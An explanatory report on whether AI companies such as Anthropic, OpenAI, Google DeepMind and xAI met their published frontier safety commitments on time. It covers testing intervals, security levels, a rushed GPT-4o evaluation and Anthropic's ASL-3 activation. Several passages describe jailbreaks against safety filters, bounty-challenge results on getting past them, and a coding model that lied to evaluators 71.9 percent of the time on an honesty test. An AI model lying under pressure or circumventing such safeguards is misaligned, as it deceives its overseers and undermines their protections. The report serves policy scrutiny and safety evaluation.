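# Whether AI companies deliver promised safety measures before their models reach danger thresholds

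## How the first safety policies worked and what they promised, 2023 to 2024

A frontier safety policy is a company's published set of rules for testing its most capable AI models and for protecting them as they grow more dangerous. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed that December, and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, in May 2024. The policies differ in name and vocabulary, but in each one the company listed abilities that would make a model dangerous, described tests for them, and promised to have certain protections in place before a model had those abilities.

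Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) concerned catastrophes that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic did not think that any model then on the market posed much risk of this. The promises were about models that did not exist yet, so no one could tell whether the companies would keep them until they released new models in later years.

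### One commitment, step by step

Most of these promises have the same form: if a model can do X, the company will have protection Y in place, and if Y is not ready, the company will wait. People call this an "if-then commitment". The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer published a year after the first policy, explains how these commitments work. All three companies adopted something close to its main example.

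The example begins with a threshold, the ability to stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. A model crosses it if it could coach a malicious person without deep expertise to a substantial chance (the primer suggests more than 10 percent) of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This person has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend.

Researchers cannot run the ideal experiment, which would give the model to one group of novices, withhold it from another, and see who succeeds. They can approximate it by setting volunteers laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps but use a harmless organism, though such studies are slow and expensive. Most tests in 2024 were much easier than the real thing, for instance a set of questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on an easy test is very unlikely to be able to coach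 a novice through the whole job, but if a model does well, the company learns only that it can no longer rule the danger out. A model can also look weaker than it is if the testers prompt it poorly or give it too few tools, and stronger than it is if it memorised similar questions during training.

Once a model can give weapons advice, the company must reliably prevent even a determined user from getting that advice, and must store the model where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to steal it. To meet the first requirement, a company can train the model to refuse, run a second AI system that watches for dangerous requests, or try to remove the knowledge from the model. It then brings in a red team, people whose job is to break the protections, and counts the protections as sufficient only if the red team fails. This was a demanding standard in 2024 because users could still "jailbreak"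 models, using certain patterns of dialogue to get them to break their rules and help with nearly any task.

If the protections are not ready, the company does not release the model or even keep a copy of it. In practice this probably means the company has to stop development earlier, at the first warning signs.

Such a commitment was attractive partly for political reasons. People who expected dangerous models within a year or two could support it, and so could people who thought such models would never come, because they expected to pay for little more than the tests. A company could also work out from the commitment what to build and roughly by when. The Carnegie Endowment acknowledged that enforcement was the weak point and warned that, over the long run, nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

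### Why the protection has to come first

For some risks, most clearly theft, a safeguard that arrives a month late is useless. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* that a thief avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief can then run the stolen model for a fraction of a cent per thousand words or so, with nobody monitoring its use.

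Training a model to refuse harmful requests would not help much if someone stole its weights. Anthropic estimated that a thief could almost certainly undo this by training the model further, at less than 1 percent of the original training cost. The danger therefore begins when the weights exist, which may be months before any release. So Anthropic promised two sets of protections: containment measures before it trained a dangerous model, and deployment measures before it let anyone use one.

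OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) committed the company to forecasting its models' abilities, because work such as hardening security takes a long time. Anthropic guessed that security for the safety level after next would need new research and several years of planning. A company that starts this work only after a test shows warning signs will be too late unless it is willing to pause until the work is done.

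The amount of security a model needs depends on who might try to steal its weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts, identified 38 ways an attacker could gain access to a model's weights, and proposed five security levels, each of which includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Whom the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks |
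| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorist groups and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, of a kind they can run more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable cyber institutions in the world |

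The step from SL2 to SL3 is larger than it looks because SL3 covers insiders and SL2 does not. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes SL5 attackers as having expertise years ahead of anything public. RAND offered the levels as a guide, not a compliance standard, but they became the common measure for security promises. Anthropic was already working from a draft of the RAND report when it wrote its policy in 2023.

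### Testing at intervals, with a margin

Serious tests take time, and a model keeps improving during training. The companies therefore promised to test at intervals and to set warning thresholds somewhat below the capability level that worried them.

They measured the intervals mainly in "effective compute". Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Effective compute is roughly the amount a developer would have needed to get the same model without improvements in technique. If a new method gets the same result from half the calculation, a training run of unchanged size counts double. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) puts the gain from better methods at about threefold a year for language models between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a company that doubled its raw compute over a year would have raised its effective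 compute about sixfold.

Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute. It aimed to set the warning threshold so that a model would become dangerous only at six times the effective compute at which it first reached that threshold. A model just below the threshold at one test would have less than four times the threshold compute at the next, so the test would catch it with at least a factor of 1.5 to spare.

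The whole scheme rests on the figure of six, and that figure is hard to establish, since a developer has to know how much further a model can grow between tripping a test and becoming dangerous. (By October 2024, as the change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* shows, the company had not designed its tests in one field around the sixfold margin.)

Anthropic also promised to test every three months, because companies improve finished models through fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and better tools. OpenAI promised to test before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) was looser. The company was "aiming" to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress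 in fine-tuning. If effective compute grew 64-fold, these rules imply about six rounds of tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind, not counting the tests due every three months. Google DeepMind also promised an "adequate" safety margin, which by the arithmetic above would have to be more than sixfold.

### What each company promised

Anthropic modelled its scheme on the biosafety levels that govern how US laboratories handle dangerous germs. An AI Safety Level, or ASL, is a set of required protections, though people also use the term loosely for a model that needs them. Anthropic placed Claude 2, then its current model, at ASL-2. Such a model might provide information about bioweapons that a search engine would not, but too unreliably to be of practical use. ASL-2 required protections that Anthropic had largely promised already: published reports on each significant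 new model, a policy on acceptable use, training to refuse harmful requests, and security against opportunistic thieves. It also required tests for signs of the next level.

A model could reach ASL-3 either by substantially raising the risk of deliberate catastrophe, compared with what search engines and textbooks already offered, or by showing early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. To test for the second, Anthropic listed five sample tasks, each meant to take a human expert between two and eight hours. One was to write a simple program that spreads itself across undefended machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks counted as a warning sign. Anthropic also said that if a rival's language model already posed a catastrophic risk, that would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to do so.

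At ASL-3 Anthropic owed the following:

- Before training such a model, security good enough that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights and states could not do so without significant expense. This is about SL3 on the RAND scale, perhaps a little more, although Anthropic left out some ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing.
- Also before training it, a definition of ASL-4 and tests for its warning signs.
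- Before using or releasing it, many dozens of hours of red-teaming on each topic by world-class experts, who would have to fail to get help that significantly enables catastrophic misuse. Automated systems would also have to watch for such misuse, among Anthropic's own staff as well as its customers.

Anthropic backed these promises with a commitment to pause scaling up its models, or to delay releasing them, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to protect them. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's statement of its approach for the British government, called this perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

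The policy also set out what a pause would involve. If a test showed warning signs before the required security was ready, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, the company would write a better test and amend the policy before resuming. If the model really was close to the threshold, training would stay stopped until Anthropic had defined the next safety level and put that level's containment measures in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would immediately lock down the weights, and its senior leadership would consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It expected the ASL-3 rules to be difficult to meet, and thought they might become relevant within a year or two.

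Anthropic's policy allowed the company to change its commitments in two ways. It could amend the policy with board approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in the company's governance, as long as it published the change before acting on it. It could also loosen the rules substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments. This emergency exception was much narrower than the escape clause that the Carnegie Endowment later sketched for such policies, under which a company might drop its commitments once any rival that ignored them came close to building more capable models.

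Anthropic had sorted models into levels, while OpenAI graded their risk in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and the ability to act autonomously. In each category, a model scored low, medium, high or critical. For weapons, low meant the model helped no more than a textbook would, and medium meant it gave real help to experts. A model scored high if it could meaningfully help anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, to create a threat. It scored critical if it could do the same for anyone at all, or could carry out the full engineering or synthesis of a weapon without human intervention. A model could also reach the top two grades by helping experts devise new threats.

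OpenAI scored each model's risk twice, first without safeguards and then with them. It would release a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards, and would continue developing one only if it scored high or below with safeguards, except for work to make the model safer. OpenAI also promised to strengthen security by the time a model scored high without safeguards.

OpenAI's release promise is harder to check than it first appears, because OpenAI itself judged whether a model met it. A model with a raw score of high could still go on sale if the company decided that its safeguards, which could include limiting access to trusted customers, brought the risk down to medium. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive named, made the decision on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group, and the board could reverse it. OpenAI did promise audits by independent third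 parties, at intervals that the advisory group would set. It described a pause in deployment or development as a last resort, though potentially a necessary one.

Google DeepMind called its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, or CCLs, and began with seven. In biology, one covered helping amateurs make known threats and another covered helping experts develop new ones. In cybersecurity, one covered fully automating opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations and another covered enabling amateurs to carry out sophisticated, severe attacks. A fifth covered a model's ability to acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. The last two covered AI research. A model would reach the lower one if it could significantly speed up work at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, and the higher one if it could fully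 automate the research at a fraction of the cost of human labour.

Google DeepMind was much less definite about what it would do at each threshold. It described five grades of security, numbered 0 to 4 and matched approximately to RAND's levels, with the top grade near SL5, and four grades of protection for deployment. It did not say which grade went with which threshold, and left that for a later version. Until then, if tests flagged a model, the company would write a response plan. If protections were not ready, it would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests, to make sure that no model crossed a threshold unprotected. Because it could choose closer testing instead of a pause, Google DeepMind had not quite promised to stop. It also hoped, but did not promise, to have the framework implemented by early 2025, the only date the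 framework gave.

Four days later, at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, these three companies and thirteen others, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the other signatories each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, in France, which Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* placed in early 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. In the extreme case, the signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all. They also agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had breached a threshold. They did not promise to let outsiders make that assessment,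 only to explain how, if at all, outsiders were involved. The signatories could change their approaches if they explained why in public.

Some later policies contained no if-then commitment. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, since updated), a comparison by the nonprofit evaluator METR, lists twelve companies that had published safety policies by December 2025. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions under which the company would halt development.

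### Judging whether a promise came on time

These texts set two kinds of deadline, one tied to a date and the other to a model's capabilities. The Seoul signatories promised a framework by the summit in France, whatever their models could do by then. OpenAI promised hardened security by the time a model scored high, however long that took. "On schedule" can therefore mean by the promised date or before the capability arrives, and a company can meet one deadline but miss the other.

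The purpose of an if-then commitment is to have protection in place before a model becomes dangerous, which is different from meeting a calendar deadline. Suppose a company promises stronger security by December and delivers it in November, but its model crossed the danger threshold in August. The company met its deadline, but a dangerous model was weakly protected for three months. If the company instead delivers the following June, six months late, and no model crosses the threshold until autumn, the result is clearly better for safety. Google DeepMind addressed both the date and the order in one sentence, setting a target of early 2025 and saying it expected this to be well before the risks materialised.

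Outsiders can easily tell when a promised date has passed, but not when a model has reached a capability threshold, because the company that promised the protection also designs the tests, runs them and decides whether an alarm was false. The tests may also never clearly show that a model has crossed the threshold. If they can only rule danger out, the protection is arguably due once they no longer can, and a company that waits for proof of danger may already be late.

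A promise can have one of six outcomes. It is kept if the protection arrived by the time it was due, and late if the protection arrived afterwards. It is moved if the company set a later date, narrowed if the company redefined the terms to require less, for example by leaving one class of thief out of a security standard, and withdrawn if the company dropped it. It is untestable if the wording is too vague for anyone to say whether the company met it, as with Google DeepMind's "adequate" margin. Anthropic's fourfold testing interval is worded exactly, but only Anthropic has the figures, so outsiders depend on what the company discloses.

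Sorting promises this way requires checking the wording that applied at the time, because the companies have often rewritten their policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, the ninth text in under three years, and Google DeepMind lists four versions of its framework up to April 2026. If a company loosens a rule and then meets the looser version, it has narrowed its original promise even though it kept the revised one.

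## The first due dates, 2024 to August 2025

### Anthropic reviews its own first year

On 15 October 2024, Anthropic replaced its first policy, by then a year old, with version 2.0. Alongside the new text, it published a review of how well it had kept its promises under the old one, listing where it had fallen short. All its models were still at ASL-2, below the thresholds for stronger protection.

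Anthropic reported four shortfalls:

- It finished its latest round of tests three days after the promised three-month interval ran out.
- It swapped the sample tasks for autonomy for different ones without amending the policy, which the policy arguably required.
- Some of its tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as having it reason in writing before it answers, or letting it try several times and keeping the best attempt.
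- In one field, as mentioned earlier, it did not design the tests around the sixfold margin.

Anthropic judged that each of these posed minimal risk. Its *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) gives the reasons: staff used the three extra days to improve the tests, the new tasks measured autonomy more accurately than the placeholders, and the models were still far enough from the thresholds.

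This is convincing for the delay and the swapped tasks. Three days is about 3 percent of the interval, and if the models were well short of the thresholds, the delay did not leave any of them underprotected. The weak techniques and the missing margin matter more, because they could cause a test to miss a dangerous model, while a short delay only postpones the result. Anthropic's evidence that its models were far from the thresholds came from the same tests, although if the gap was large enough, that conclusion would hold even if the tests somewhat underestimated the models' capabilities.

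The missing margin also shows that some of the 2023 promises were hard to keep. In September 2023 Anthropic had promised a measurement that it still did not know how to make a year later. It wrote that its techniques could not yet confidently predict how far a model was from danger, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It thought the lack of numerical predictions mattered little while abilities improved smoothly with scale, but that such predictions might become necessary later.

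Version 2.0 also doubled the testing interval to six months, which Anthropic said would avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation" (elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability). Anthropic had been late on the original promise once, by three days, before it narrowed the promise. There was a reasonable case for the change, since a hurried test can miss more than a late one. But it also let the company spend twice as long improving a finished model before it had to test the model again. This added little risk in 2024 but would add more as models came closer to the thresholds.

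After a year under its policy, Anthropic concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed a better process for tracking compliance. It advertised for a head of responsible scaling to coordinate the work.

### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI had promised to test its models before release, but it had not committed to a minimum testing period. Its first major release under its new framework was GPT-4o, a model for ChatGPT that it launched in May 2024. That July, a Washington Post article reprinted in the Sun Journal reported that testers had fit the framework's evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees, to meet a launch date that OpenAI's leaders had set.

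The report relied on three anonymous sources who knew about the episode. "We basically failed at the process," one of the sources said. They said some members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

OpenAI did not dispute the timing. Its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. She added that OpenAI had initially held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. A member of the testing team, also speaking anonymously, confirmed that the tests took place within one week and said this was enough time to complete them, but conceded that the schedule had been "squeezed".

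This person also described the preparations. The team rehearsed for weeks before it had the final model and kept human evaluators ready in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to study the results. In April it had also agreed with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

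OpenAI kept the promise as worded. It tested the model before releasing it, and nobody in the report says that the tests missed a dangerous ability. The employees who complained had expected the model to pass. The fallback also offered protection, because OpenAI could have responded to a bad result by releasing a different model on the same date.

The quality of the evidence suffered. Testers with one week have less time to draw out everything a model can do, and advisers who see the results at the last moment have little chance to question them. This probably made no difference for a model that nobody expected to be near a threshold, but a similar schedule would be much more dangerous for a model that was close to one.

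The team member said afterwards that OpenAI was "rethinking our whole way of doing it", and Held said the company had committed to allowing more time in future. Neither said how much more, so it would be hard to tell whether OpenAI kept this new promise.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI had made a different sort of promise in July 2023, five months before it published its framework. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would try to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder and its chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI said it had no solution to this problem and that such systems could arrive within the decade. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

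The team lasted ten months. OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure the day after it launched GPT-4o, and Leike resigned later that week. The company then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had at times been "struggling for compute".

For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune report, Kahn (2024) spoke to six people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received anything close to the promised amount. It got a much smaller share through the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budget rounds. Five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman,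 who soon returned. One said it had been a problem from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's requests for comment.

In an investigation of Altman's record for The New Yorker, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz found that the team received only about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power, on its oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's April 2026 summary of their article.

It is difficult to show that OpenAI broke the promise as written. One of Kahn's sources said the company never explained how it would calculate the 20 percent. It might have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, or 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and nearly all the rest in the fourth. On the last reading, a team with 1 or 2 percent in its first year was on schedule. OpenAI had also promised the compute for work on the problem, not strictly for this team, since it expected "many teams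 to contribute". The four-year period does not end until July 2027.

Even so, "withdrawn" is the fairest description. OpenAI's announcement called the team its "chief basic research bet", but the company closed it less than a year into the planned four years. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike by describing an approach that would emphasize testing models under development much more than theoretical work to make later, more powerful ones safe. Most of the evidence about the chips comes from anonymous sources, some of whom feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. But there were six of them, and Leike had said much the same under his own name.

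This set back preparatory research, but no model on sale in 2024 lost a safeguard because of it. The team published one experiment, in December 2023, on getting a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but according to Kahn's source, the lack of chips held back its more ambitious ideas. Research of this kind takes years, so it should be done long before anyone needs the results.

The case also differs from Anthropic's missing safety margin because OpenAI could have provided the chips without any scientific discovery, by taking them from other uses. The difficulty of the research therefore cannot explain why the team did not get them.

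### Who published a framework by February 2025

The Seoul promise was the easiest of the early promises to check because it had a public due date, the start of the Paris summit on 10 February 2025, and required a public document. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, graded all sixteen original signatories. The Midas Project (2025) reported in a press release nine days after the deadline that ten had not fulfilled every part of the commitment. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, breaks down the same count into six companies that had complied fully, four that had complied in part, and six that had fallen short.

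These grades cover content as well as timing. The commitment specified what a framework had to contain, so a company could publish on time and still comply only in part. The Midas Project listed Meta among the companies that fell short on at least one required component. It also found the thresholds vague even at companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft.

METR keeps a simpler record that tracks only whether each company has published a safety policy. By December 2025 four more companies had joined the commitments, bringing the total to twenty, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* covered them all.

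| Position in December 2025 | Original sixteen signatories | Companies that joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Had published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Had published something related | IBM, Samsung | none |
| Had published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, Minimax |

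IBM had summarised its existing practices for governing AI but had not set out a framework for severe risks. Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices.

Ten of the original sixteen companies had published a framework by December, the same number that had complied fully or in part in February. The six that still had nothing suitable match the number that The Midas Project failed. It seems, then, that hardly any company used the extra ten months to catch up. The clear exception is xAI, which met the deadline only with a draft.

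A company without a framework has not said which abilities it would treat as dangerous or what it would do about them, so nobody can later say that it delivered a promised safeguard late. The missing framework does not in itself make its models less safe. Inflection AI or Mistral may protect its models in undisclosed ways, and a company whose models are well behind the leaders may not need strong protections yet.

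Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and it sorts models into moderate, high and critical risk. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes Meta's promise to stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk.

However, Meta defined its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. This appears to set a high bar, because Meta might reasonably conclude that its model did not uniquely enable an attack if the attacker could get the same help from a rival's model. Anthropic's first policy had ruled out that excuse. As of December 2025, METR's index listed no revision of Meta's framework since its first publication.

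### xAI's draft, deadline and limits

xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, published its draft on the day of the Paris deadline. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on The Midas Project's monitoring, describes it as largely placeholders. xAI gave itself another three months to publish a finished version, which made it due on 10 May 2025. That date passed without one, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported at the time.

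In July, xAI launched Grok 4 without a safety report, according to *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025). xAI had not published a finished policy or Grok 4's safety test results, so outsiders could not tell whether the model had adequate protections. This delay was more serious than Anthropic's three-day delay because xAI released the kind of model the policy was supposed to govern while the policy was overdue.

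The finished text came out on 20 August 2025, 191 days after the Paris deadline and 102 days after xAI's own. In one respect it was better than most of its rivals' policies, because xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) contains two numerical conditions for releasing a model:

- The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal set about biology and chemistry.
- It must lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer when it is under pressure to lie.

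Anyone who knows a model's scores can tell whether it meets these conditions, but both conditions measure the model's behavior rather than its capabilities. A model could become far more capable of helping with a weapon without coming closer to either limit, as long as it refused nearly all the restricted questions. The honesty limit is also very lenient, since a model that lied 49 percent of the time would pass.

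xAI described some actual safeguards as well. Filters watched users' conversations for five kinds of help with biological and chemical weapons, including planning an attack, getting around controls on supplies, and laboratory methods. Against cyberattacks the company relied on training and instructing its models to refuse, because outside testers had found them less capable than a human professional. It said its security was good enough to stop a motivated thief who did not work for a state.

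xAI also wrote that the benefits of certain kinds of release might outweigh a risk identified by a benchmark. For example, it said it might still give trusted parties a model that could be misused for cyberattacks if doing so would help defenders more than attackers.

Gallagher reports that one week after publishing the honesty limit, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software, which had exceeded the limit by lying 71.9 percent of the time on MASK. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. The August text contains no exception for coding models, although xAI could perhaps have appealed to the clause about benefits. Gallagher replies that loss of control is arguably a greater risk with a model that carries out tasks on its own, as coding models often do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just inside the limit.

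This failure is more serious than a late test or a late document, because xAI released a model that its own rule, read plainly, prohibited it from releasing. It is unclear how much danger resulted. A high score on MASK shows that a model lies readily under pressure in a test, but it doesn't show that the model could escape anyone's control. Still, xAI had chosen both the test and the limit itself, and had published them only a week earlier, when it probably already had a good idea of how the new model behaved.

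xAI has revised the text at least twice since then. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, was written to comply with a new Californian law and kept both limits. It replaced the company's own definition of a catastrophe, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, with the law's, which starts at 50 people killed or seriously injured.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force from 30 June, is stronger in some places. xAI now says it will go ahead with developing a model, as well as with releasing it, only if the risks are acceptable. Its defences against cyberattacks now include filters and monitoring, and its security goal covers thieves who work for states.

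But the sections on how xAI decides whether a risk is acceptable no longer contain either number. xAI instead promises an "overall judgment based on all the available evidence", with an unspecified margin of safety. In August 2025, a single published score showed that Grok Code Fast 1 was over the limit. Under the 2026 text, a model with the same score could pass if xAI judged the risk acceptable.

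## Anthropic reaches its first threshold, spring 2025

Until May 2025 Anthropic kept every Claude model at ASL-2, so it had not yet needed to deliver the stronger protections in its policy. The first full test of an if-then commitment came on 22 May, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. It was the first model for which the company could not rule out serious help with biological weapons, and Anthropic put its ASL-3 protections into effect the same day.

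| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early in the year | Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet under ASL-2, notices some progress on weapons-related tasks, and decides to prepare ASL-3 for its next top model |
| 31 March | Version 2.1 of the policy adds and splits thresholds, and drops the promise to define the next safety level in advance |
| 14 May | Version 2.2 reduces the range of insiders that ASL-3 security has to stop |
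| 18 May | A bounty program for breaking the new filters, tested on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ends |
| 22 May | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 |

### The threshold

Anthropic named the threshold CBRN-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Anthropic assumes these people have funding and up to a year, and compares what they could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023. If it instead compared each model with what was already on the market, many small increases could add up to a large danger without any one model crossing the threshold.

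Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below the threshold. If it couldn't, it had to treat the model as having crossed it, even without proof that the model was dangerous. It then had to apply the ASL-3 protections and check that the model did not need ASL-4.

If the protections were not ready, Anthropic could use substitutes that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If those failed too, it had to withdraw the model or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It also could not train an equally capable model until the security was in place, but in 2026 it withdrew its promise to pause.

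### What the tests showed

The most informative test was a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two new models reports average scores of 25 percent for the internet group and 63 percent for the group with Claude Opus 4. All the participants still made critical errors.

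Anthropic also had the models work through two long virology tasks on their own, and compared their answers to 33 questions about bioweapons with experts' answers.

| Test | Anthropic's lines | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, score relative to internet group | Up to 2.8 times acceptable; 5 times or more a significant added risk | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |
| Virology task 1 | Below 50% rules the danger out; above 80% rules it in | 55% | 83% |
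| Virology task 2 | Same | 63.5% | 72% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

Claude Opus 4 stayed below the 2.8 line in the planning trial, but Anthropic decided that the result was too close to rule the danger out. This was sensible, because each average was uncertain by 13 percentage points either way. Had the internet group scored 22 percent instead of 25, the ratio would have been 2.86. (The upper line was out of reach, since even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high as the internet group's.)

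The other evidence was mixed. Claude Opus 4 scored above the upper line on one virology task. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists, who questioned the model over three days, found that it posed substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but also that it made errors that would have stopped many attackers. On the 33 questions, the model did slightly worse than its predecessor, although Anthropic considered the grading unreliable.

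Anthropic described its decision to apply ASL-3 as precautionary, but its own policy also required it, because the company could not make the case for staying at ASL-2. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic also wanted to begin before the protections were strictly necessary because it expected to need several rounds of improvement. Anthropic kept the option of returning the model to ASL-2 if further tests showed it did not need ASL-3.

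Anthropic's decision to leave Claude Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 is more open to question. The model's scores on both virology tasks fell in the middle band, which called for more evaluation under Anthropic's rules. Anthropic relied on the planning trial, which had used an earlier and probably weaker version of the model, and on Deloitte's finding that the model was about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Filters, bounties and trusted users

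Anthropic designed its protections to stop an amateur attacker who needs dozens of answers from the model over weeks or months. Such an attacker would need a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question. The protections therefore do not aim to stop someone from extracting a single widely available fact, such as the chemical formula of sarin.

The main defence is a pair of filters called Constitutional Classifiers, which are language models separate from Claude. They check users' messages and Claude's answers, and cut off dangerous answers as Claude produces them. To train them, Anthropic listed forbidden uses, harmless uses and uses in between, then generated artificial conversations of each kind. At launch the filters covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

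Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives several measurements of how well they work:

- In a public challenge against earlier filters, which guarded against chemical weapons, 339 people got past the filters on the first question. Only four got answers to all eight, and they took 50 hours on average and at least 33.
- The near-final filters blocked 99.7 percent of about 10,000 attempts that applied known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions.
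- On a set of successful attacks from earlier bounty hunters, they blocked 98.3 percent, compared with 93.1 percent for an older system that had withstood thousands of hours of attack.
- Anthropic gave eight novices a working jailbreak, and their plans for acquiring a virus were no better than those of eight people with only the internet. Eight others with an unprotected model did much better.

These results support the claim that jailbreaking had become much harder, but the evidence is limited. The filters Anthropic deployed were smaller than those in the public challenge and had to raise fewer false alarms, so they may be easier to beat. Tests against known attacks also poorly predict how filters will handle new ones. The trial with novices was small and covered only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warned against assuming that every jailbreak would weaken the model's answers as much as this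 one did.

Anthropic predicted that a publicly known universal jailbreak that worked against the filters would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or as many as 36 to 73 days a year. This is tolerable if an attacker needs steady help for weeks and Anthropic blocks each jailbreak quickly. It is much less reassuring if an attacker can get most of what they need in an afternoon, and Anthropic said it was not confident about how likely that was.

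Much therefore depends on finding and closing the gaps. Anthropic runs slower, more accurate checks on conversations after the fact, and pays outside firms to look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets. It also pays bounties through a program that replaced one that ended on 18 May. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) says the earlier program offered up to $25,000. The replacement paid between $1,500 and $26,000. Someone who spent 50 hours earning the $26,000 prize would make $520 an hour.

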